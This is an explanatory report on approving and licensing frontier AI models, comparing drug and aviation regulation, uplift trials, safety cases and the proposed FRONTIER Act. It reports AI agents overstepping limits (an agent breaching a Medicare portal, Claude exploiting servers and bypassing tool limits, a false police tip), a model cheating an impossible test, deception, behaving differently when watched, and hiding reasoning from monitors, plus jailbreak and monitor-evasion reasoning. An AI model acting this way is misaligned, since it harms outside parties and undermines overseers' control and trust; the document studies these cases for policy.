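A regulator could instead ignore benefits and judge safety alone, as the FDA did until 1962. Aircraft officials also certify planes without considering whether they are needed. But without benefits to weigh, the regulator would need a fixed limit on risk. For example, it would have to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much, however useful the model is in other ways.

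A regulator could also approve a model only for certain users, as the FDA approves a drug for certain patients. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar in April 2026, when it offered Mythos Preview only to selected customers. Doctors decide which patients fit a drug's label, but an AI developer would have to check its customers itself and would lose money each time it turned one away.

### Risks to people who never agreed to them

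Most of a drug's risk falls on the person who takes it. That person can read the warnings, talk to a doctor and refuse. Antibiotics are one exception, because their overuse breeds resistant bacteria that can infect other people. With AI, harm to other people is common. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, though they may never have used AI. AI Now's memo makes a similar distinction between the organisations that buy an AI system and the people they use it on. An employer might be happy with a program that unfairly rejects good applicants.

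One of the main justifications for drug approval is that a patient can accept a serious risk for the chance of a cure. This justification is weaker for AI models because they can harm strangers, and users cannot accept that risk on their behalf. Trials are also harder to design for models, because researchers can watch the volunteers who take a drug but don't know in advance whom a model might harm.

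The same difference strengthens the case for some kind of regulation. Buyers will eventually abandon a drug that injures them, but a model that helps its users harm others may stay popular. *Certified Safe* describes this as a market failure, in which developers and users get most of the rewards while the risks are spread across the whole population.

### Harm before release

Hardly anyone would want to steal a drug that never reached the market, but an unreleased AI model is a more attractive target. A thief who copies the file containing its weights gets the model without paying to train it. *Certified Safe* cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, which found that even large investments in security might not stop a determined state from stealing a model.

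A model can also do damage itself while its developer is still testing it. In 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI's researchers had asked it to find out about public spending on medicines, and it tried different ways to get the information, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The agent reached files that were not public, though investigators had found no evidence that it saw personal information. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that this happened "during internal training and evaluation".

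Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that the model was unreleased. It got into the portal on 18 June, but OpenAI did not find out until August. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, in an email to a general address. At a parliamentary hearing in October, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said that OpenAI would support a law requiring companies to report such breaches.

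Three days after that hearing, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described similar behaviour by Claude on real websites, some run by American federal, state and local agencies. In one type of case, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server. In others, it submitted sensitive forms it should not have, reached data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal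 Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

Approval at release would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had not released the model. It might not have prevented the false police tip either, since Haiku 4.5 was already on sale.

Tests for approval can even add to the danger. To find out what a model can do, evaluators often switch off the safeguards it would have after release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that such safeguards were off during the break-ins it reported in July, when an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that one of the models involved was used only for Anthropic's internal research. The UK government's AI Security Institute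 had a similar problem when it deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. A regulator that demands more hacking tests therefore has to make sure that the testers can contain the models. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to use sealed environments by default, check them before every evaluation and monitor the model as it works.

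Drug law is a good model for when to regulate AI, because the FDA's control starts before the first human trial. An AI regulator could likewise step in before a large training run, before a developer connects a new model to the internet, or before its staff start using the model widely. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for training runs, some later modifications and the data centres themselves.

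Such early checks would slow developers' everyday work. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data while it was still unavailable to the public, and a delay before internal use would have held up that work. The incidents of 2026 are a strong argument against relying on a single check at release, but a much weaker one against approval in general.

### Which conditions AI meets

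| Condition | Frontier AI in 2026 | What would improve the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable firms | Met for developers, though not for all deployers | Making one company answerable for each model |
| Visible development | Partly met: large training runs are hard to hide, but later changes and internal use are not | Reports from data centres, and notice before internal use |
| Identifiable product | Partly met: the weights are easy to identify, but small changes can matter a great deal | A rule on which changes require new tests |
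| Visible testing | Partly met: detailed records can exist, but outsiders have little access | A right for inspectors to read the records |
| An industry that can be policed | Partly met: there are few leading developers, but no equivalent of doctors and insurers, and models cross borders easily | Agreements between countries, and outside bodies with the power to refuse unsafe models |
| Known and measurable harms | Unmet for the most serious harms | Better methods of testing |

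Governments could make most of these improvements through laws and agreements, but they cannot legislate a reliable way to measure catastrophic risk. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of such a measure may be the most important obstacle. If they are right, an approval agency could have all the necessary legal powers and still not know which models to approve.

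## What tests before release can show about a model

Drug regulators rely mainly on randomized trials, which measure what happens to the people who take the drug. AI models have no single equivalent test. Developers and outside evaluators combine several kinds of evidence, most of which concerns the model alone, without its future users.

| Kind of evidence | What it measures | What it cannot show | Closest step for a drug |
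|---|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmark: a fixed set of questions or tasks | What the model can do by itself | Whether a person could use that ability to cause harm | Laboratory tests |
| Adversarial testing: experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour | Which failures skilled people can find in the time they have | Failures that nobody looked for | None |
| Uplift trial: people attempt a task with or without the model | How much the model helps those people with that task | Its effect on other tasks, other users or later models | A randomized trial |
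| Safeguard test: experts try to get past filters and refusals | How much effort a bypass takes | How many people will try, or what new methods they will find | Tests of child-resistant bottle caps |
| Conduct test: the model gets a chance to lie, cheat or exceed its instructions | How the model acts in that situation | Whether it acts the same way in real use | None, because a drug cannot detect a trial |
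| Staged release: selected customers use the model first | What goes wrong in their everyday use | What criminals would do with it | Trials on growing numbers of patients |

Low benchmark scores used to be reassuring, because a model that knew much less about viruses than a specialist probably could not replace one. This reasoning stopped applying in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as METR (2026) recounts. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying it out.

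Models can also cheat on tests, and one that succeeds may get a high score for an ability it does not have. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, once ran a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a setup error. The model being tested tried to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing system.

### Trials with and without AI

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as the change in what people can do that results from access to AI. A randomized uplift trial is the closest thing AI has to a drug trial. The model takes the place of the drug, and the control group works without it.

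*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a biology laboratory, which took place in the summer of 2025. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots.) The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

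The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but the organisers told them only the goal of each task. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Only 4 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 people without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

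The AI group did better on parts of the work. In that group, 68.8 percent kept cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, although chance could explain a gap of that size. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

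A trial like this can easily miss a real effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, recommends that researchers state which effects an experiment is large enough to detect. Otherwise readers may take "no significant difference" to mean "no difference".

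*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when people did all the work on a computer. Fifty-seven novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They got about 5 percent right with the internet alone and over 17 percent right when they could also use several AI models. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On one virology test, novices with AI scored 28 percent on average, while experts without AI scored 22 percent but had at most half an hour for each question.

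This study was only partly randomized. The researchers assigned 47 participants with science or engineering backgrounds to work either with or without AI, while the other 10 alternated between the two. Almost 90 percent of the people using AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so the difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap between their results. Laboratory work depends on skills that people learn by watching, and both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, and a novice may not notice such a mistake. A regulator that saw only the computer study would be much more worried than one that saw only the laboratory trial.

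Neither study covers the whole route to a weapon. The Active Site participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. METR adds that a trial with novices addresses only one question about misuse. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define.

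*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers should measure success at many points along the way and record how people use the AI, rather than aim for a single yes-or-no result. A regulator must still approve or reject each model, but such a record would help it judge the next one. If novices failed mainly because the old model chose the wrong DNA, for example, a new model that chooses correctly deserves more attention than its overall score suggests.

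### How quickly the results go out of date

A good drug trial can stay useful for decades because the molecule stays the same. The AI changed during the eight-week Active Site trial, with the AI group receiving GPT-5 in week six and Claude Opus 4.1 in week eight. METR counts four new frontier models launched during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended.

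Two experiments with programmers show how much can change in that time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on software they knew well. Nearly every task was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. This is a good reason to run trials instead of asking users whether a model helps them.

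A second experiment began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten programmers who had also been in the first study, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For 47 new participants, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero change. But METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason.

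The control group may become the hardest part of an uplift trial to arrange. A patient in a drug trial usually cannot buy the experimental drug at a shop, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people in the control group of an AI trial can use a commercial model at home. As more people depend on AI, researchers may have to compare a new model with last year's model instead of no AI.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and relying on benchmarks in between. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, but its cost of 1.9 million dollars was small compared with the hundreds of millions that a leading model costs to develop. The proposal only makes sense when a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it would not suit open-weight models.

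Even an old result can settle some arguments. Before seeing the Active Site trial's results, experts and professional forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. Both figures were much too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the experts' and forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. The success rate without AI also gives later trials a baseline.

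### A million prompts without a failure

The great advantage of AI tests over drug trials is their size. Recruiting 3,000 patients is slow and expensive, while a developer can send a model a million test prompts. But a popular model answers far more prompts after release than any test could include.

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10 million, and its developer tests it on a million prompts chosen at random, the test has about a 90 percent chance of finding no failures, since (1 − 10⁻⁷)^(10⁶) ≈ 0.90. If the public then sends the model a billion prompts a day, it will give about 100 dangerous answers each day.

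If a model answers a million test prompts without a failure, the rule of three shows only that its failure rate is probably below 3 in a million. At that rate, a model that receives a billion prompts a day could fail up to 3,000 times a day. To show that the model probably fails less than once a day, the developer would need about 3 billion test prompts without a failure, and a person or another program would have to check every answer.

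Even this calculation overstates what the test shows, because it assumes that future prompts will resemble the random sample. Attackers instead keep rewording a request until the model complies. A model might give a dangerous answer only when the request takes the form of a strange story that ordinary users almost never write. The failure rate in a random sample would be tiny, but an attacker who discovered the trick could use it every time and teach it to others.

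For safeguards, it is therefore more useful to measure how long a skilled attacker needs to get past them. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, says that AISI's testers found some way past the safeguards of every system they examined. But the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. That is a large improvement, but several hours would hardly stop a determined criminal group. The figure also depends on the methods these testers knew.

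Realistic tests of attacks carry their own risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after AI agents took unauthorised actions online during hacking tests. The institute resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each test. The limits make an accident less likely but also make the test less like a real attack.

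Staged release avoids some of these problems because the developer can watch people use the model for real work and fix faults before more people get access. It is a poor test for deliberate misuse, though, because the customers a company trusts with early access, such as those who first received Anthropic's Mythos Preview, are probably among the people least likely to attempt it.

### No danger found, or shown to be safe

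The Active Site trial is a case where the outcome would depend on who has the burden of proof. If an authority must prove that a model helps novices build viruses before blocking it, the trial would not be enough, because its confidence interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect. If the developer must instead prove that its model does not double novices' success rate, the trial would not be enough either, because the interval also includes 2, which would mean a doubling.

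To show that a model is safe in this respect, a developer would have to set the largest tolerable increase in advance and run a trial big enough for the whole confidence interval to fall below it. Failing to find danger is much easier, especially with a small or careless trial. Bengio and colleagues describe developers who could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Those developers had not shown that their models were either dangerous or safe.

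A trial may also underestimate what a model can do, even if the model never changes. METR notes that many participants are slow to learn how to use AI well, and that other companies may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. METR concludes that policymakers should treat each test as one source of evidence among several. It would also like researchers to spend less time proving that today's models are safe and more time working out how to recognise a dangerous one.

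### Testing how a model behaves

Conduct tests deal with loss of control. Testers give a model a task and a chance to misbehave, for example by hiding a mistake or using a password without permission. Models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested or watched, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

Testers can look for hidden motives in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this method is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), a report from AISI, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

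A tester who reads a model's reasoning and sees nothing wrong can be less sure than before that nothing is wrong, partly because models can now do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did no written working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could do this only with problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

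Tests can still change what a company does. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. People expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back with them, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Such behavior is particularly risky in a model that works alone for long periods.

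Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level in 2025 partly because of its own uplift trials with novices.

These cases are good evidence that testing before release is worthwhile. A single serious fault can justify holding a model back, even if the tests would have missed many others. But these cases do not show how many faults the same tests missed in models that were released. Outsiders also have difficulty finding this out because, as the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out, safety claims about AI rest on tests by the companies themselves or by evaluators they choose.

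### From test scores to a safety argument

A regulator given a list of test scores still has to work out what they mean for its decision. A structured safety argument, often called a safety case in engineering, starts with the claim that matters for that decision and breaks it into smaller claims that people can check.

A developer might claim that its new model will not help criminals shut down a hospital's computers. The simplest support would be poor hacking results, both on benchmarks and in tests by experts who tried to get the most out of the model. If the model is good at hacking, the developer needs a longer argument, for example that filters stop most requests for such help, monitors catch most of the attackers who get past the filters, and staff can close those attackers' accounts before they do damage. The developer would also have to show that nobody can steal the weights and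 run the model without these protections.

Writing the argument out exposes its assumptions. If the filters stop 99 percent of attempts and the monitors catch 90 percent of the rest, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. But this assumes that attacks that get past the filters are no more likely than others to get past the monitors. An attacker who convincingly pretends to work for the hospital's security team might get past both, and if every attack that passed the filters also passed the monitors, one attempt in 100 would succeed. A reviewer who spots this assumption can ask the developer to test the monitors on the requests that got past the filters.

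Outsiders can also test the parts separately. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) suggests that independent evaluators working inside a company should check its claims, such as that its monitors cover all internal use of a model and would detect a model running out of control.

A safety argument can show when old evidence no longer applies. If the argument relies on a model's filters, for example, it fails once someone removes them. The argument can also cover the period after release. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes safety as depending increasingly on checks before release, monitoring during use and investigation after something goes wrong.

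Like a developer's argument that a model is safe, a new drug application combines many kinds of evidence, from animal tests to factory records. But the application's most important claims rest on trials that directly measure what the regulator cares about, such as whether patients recover. Researchers cannot run a trial that ends in a mass attack, so an AI developer has to infer that risk from smaller steps. If the developer overlooks one way the model could cause harm, its conclusion may be false even if every claim supporting it is true.

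## Permits for models, for developers and for evaluators

A regulator's verdict on a developer's safety argument has to have consequences. A law can require a permit for each model, for the company that trains it, or for the outside evaluators who check the company's work. American lawmakers and researchers have proposed all three since 2023, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

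### Certifying each model

*Certified Safe* contains a detailed plan for approving models one at a time. The plan follows the process the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify a new type of aircraft, with a hypothetical "Federal AI Administration" doing the same for AI. The developer would need the regulator's agreement at the end of each stage to go on.

First, the developer reports how much computation it plans to use. Only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations go through the rest of the process, though the regulator could also include a smaller model with an unusual design. The developer then applies for permission to train. It must describe the model, the training data, the schedule and the security of its data centres, and predict how capable the model will be at several points during training.

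These predictions serve as an early warning. Suppose a developer expects its model to solve 30 to 40 percent of a set of hacking problems halfway through training, but the model solves 60 percent. The developer would have to revise its forecast and perhaps tighten its security, and the regulator could pause the training. Developers have a reason to forecast honestly, because guessing too low risks a delay and guessing too high means paying for precautions they don't need.

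While the model trains, which usually takes several months, the developer and the regulator agree on a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis. Aviation requirements can be as specific as keeping an aircraft's emergency lights bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for new designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. An AI regulator might similarly require a model that can browse the web by itself to obey the files that list which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid. The developer plans at least one experiment for each requirement, and doing this during training saves time later.

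After training, the developer runs the experiments and explains how the results meet each requirement. Officials have full access to the model and repeat some of the experiments, without telling the developer in advance which ones. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can retrain it and repeat many of the experiments, or ask to release it more narrowly. For example, a model too good at hacking to release to the general public might still be suitable for a few security companies.

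Finally, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that lists the conditions under which the developer may use or sell the model. Any other use is illegal, including use inside the company. The developer must keep testing the model as new tools make it more capable, report harmful incidents, tell the regulator about further training and admit inspectors. If a criminal used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the regulator could check whether the developer had met the card's conditions, and suspend the certificate if it had not.

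The certification basis is the hardest part to copy from aviation. An inspector can time an emergency light, but there is no agreed test for whether a model gives criminals too much help. *Certified Safe* suggests that early versions could rely more on general principles, and it doesn't supply a list of requirements. General principles would be easier to write, but they would leave officials and developers more to argue about.

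The plan's best evidence is aviation's safety record. As of 2024, only two people had died on American commercial flights since 2010. But that figure excludes the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and a House committee that investigated the crashes criticised the agency for leaving too much of the checking to Boeing's employees. An AI regulator would also be tempted to leave too much of the checking to developers, because they know their models best.

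*Safe before sale* (2023), written by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, draws on the FDA instead of the FAA. It deals less with the steps of an approval process and more with the regulator's powers. Stein and Dunlop point out that the FDA can inspect a drug company's data and systems at any time and reviews new evidence on approved drugs every six to twelve months. *Certified Safe* also proposes continued checks after a model's release, but it would not require developers to renew their certificates regularly, because new models replace old ones so quickly. Regular renewal makes more sense for a model that stays in use for years inside other companies' products.

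### Licensing the company

Most proposals after the May 2023 Senate hearing were for licences. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments needed safety standards for frontier developers, a way to see what the developers were doing, and a way to make them comply. They recognised that smaller organisations might struggle with the cost of complying, and suggested subsidies.

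In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for a law. Under it, a new oversight body would license developers of advanced models if they maintained programmes for managing risk and data, testing models before release and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit any company that applied. The conditions mostly concern how a company works, so one licence could cover many models.

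Such a licence can address several dangers that approval at the point of sale misses. It can require a developer to protect its weights from thieves before the model is finished, and to control what its staff and AI agents do with unreleased models. It can also require the company to report accidents during testing, like the Medicare breach. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had this kind of protection in mind when he told senators in 2023 that the country needed a licensing regime that guarantees security before companies deploy their models.

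But a good company can still make a dangerous model. An official who has approved a developer's security and testing procedures may not know whether the next model can design a virus. Suspending the licence is also a drastic penalty. If the suspension covered all the company's models, hospitals, banks and schools would lose the harmless ones they depended on. A regulator might hesitate to do that over a single fault, and the developer would know it. Officials would also need smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on one model.

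Neither proposal became law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only to decide which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hawley and Blumenthal later moved from licensing companies towards testing models, with a 2025 bill for a federal evaluation programme. In September 2026, a safety bill of Hawley's was among three AI bills in the Senate that had no timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

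### Licensing the evaluators

A government that lacks the staff to examine models could license private experts to do it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed such a system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Companies would have to buy oversight from private regulators, and the government would license those regulators and check their results.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would enact a version of this idea. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026. He had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reported that the sponsors took it from a broader proposal, the Great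 American AI Act.

The July version covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It divides these developers into three tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years. Developers in each tier have all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
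|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register; publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it; hire an auditor every year to check |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the company's precautions are good enough |

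A large developer may not train or operate a frontier model without registering, so registration resembles a licence, but the bill gives officials no power to refuse it on safety grounds. To register, the company only has to file a statement about its owners, addresses and contacts and pay a fee. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, which is trivial for a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI.

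The bill's real licence is for the evaluators, which it calls independent verification organisations. A new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would examine each applicant's methods, staff and independence from the AI industry. An evaluator could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act, an exception that gives evaluators a reason to report problems.

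The annual auditor checks whether a company has followed its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could easily pass. The licensed evaluator would also have to judge whether the plan is good enough, and would cover models the company uses only internally. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to explain what it intends to do about the recommendations, and the evaluator would have another week to comment on the answer.

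The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the rules. Developers would not need to hire an evaluator until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take a client. The first report might not arrive until two years after the bill became law.

The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Raising it protects small developers as training runs grow, but the inability to lower it could become a loophole if developers learn to make dangerous models with less computation. *Certified Safe* gives an example of how quickly efficiency improves. By late 2023, a model one-fortieth the size of the best model of 2021 could outperform it.

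### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The evaluator has to decide whether a developer's precautions are "adequate to ensure" that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. This closely resembles the FDA's judgement that a drug's benefits outweigh its known risks.

The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. An attack that shut down one hospital's computers might therefore be too small to count, even if several patients died.

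Suppose an evaluator estimates that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people. That is 100 expected deaths. If the same model is likely to speed up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives, it passes the test. But if the true chance of an attack is 1 in 500, the expected deaths rise to 2,000 and the model fails. No existing method can reliably tell these two probabilities apart, so the result would depend heavily on the evaluator's judgement.

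Oddly for a safety law, a developer passes the test once the benefits outweigh the risk, even if one more inexpensive filter would cut the risk in half. A very useful model could pass with a risk that nobody would accept in a less useful one. Patients who take a drug usually receive both its benefit and its risk, but the victims of an attack carried out with a model may never have used it.

A larger difference from drug approval is that the July bill would let a developer release a model before any evaluator had looked at it. The developer would only have to publish its own report by the day of release. Even the American drug law of 1938 was stricter, because it gave officials 60 days to object before sales began.

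An unfavorable evaluation would not stop the model either. Under the bill, the company would have to respond in writing, and later regulations would specify when to require corrective action. If the evaluator believes the danger is imminent, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary can then issue an emergency order to restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgement that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and it lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary normally has to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts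 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

These are strong powers, and they reach models that are still in training, but officials can use them only if a catastrophe is present or "imminent". Suppose a developer cannot rule out, as happened in 2025, that its new model would help novices make biological weapons. Under the proposal in *Certified Safe*, the model would stay off the market until the developer had shown that its safeguards worked. Under the July bill, it could go on sale, and an official would need evidence of such a catastrophe to stop it. An order would also come too late for an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

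The bill would help more in a case like the Medicare breach. It does not define "loss of control", but if the breach counted as one, OpenAI would have had to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of discovering it. OpenAI would also have had to send the department regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The bill would not have required OpenAI to tell the foreign government whose computers the model had entered.

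Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency powers. That would limit the reviews that the executive branch has been conducting without a specific law. The sponsors also wanted to override state laws on the same subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the main targets.

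### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

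Anthropic's draft sets much the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act, but the model would stay in use until a judge agreed that it was dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Courts normally could not review a provisional order, and could overturn a final one only if it was unlawful or unreasonable.

A judge would protect a developer from an official who wanted to punish it for political reasons. That risk is serious when one cabinet member can halt a company's main product. But a court may need days or weeks to understand a technical dispute, and the government would have to assemble its evidence before acting. The FRONTIER Act's short provisional order suits an emergency better. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by letting a judge review the order within a few days.

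If evaluators did not need a licence, evaluations would start sooner, since few organisations can do this work and officials would need time to examine them. But no official would have to check an evaluator's competence or independence before it began, and regulators could not revoke its licence if it did poor work.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They also objected that the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

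### Who pays the evaluator?

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose and hire its own evaluator. An evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. The small market makes this problem worse, because only a handful of developers are large enough to need a licensed evaluator, and losing one client could ruin an evaluator's business.

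An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the method of paying auditors can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly chose some factories for a new system in which the researchers assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them, and a second team repeated some of their measurements. Auditors under the old system regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. They reported more truthfully under the new system, and the factories then polluted less.

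Measuring smoke is much easier than judging a frontier model, so a second team might not be able to tell whether an AI evaluator was dishonest or had just reached a different conclusion. But auditors slanted their reports even when the facts were easy to check, and AI evaluators would have more room to do so when the facts are uncertain.

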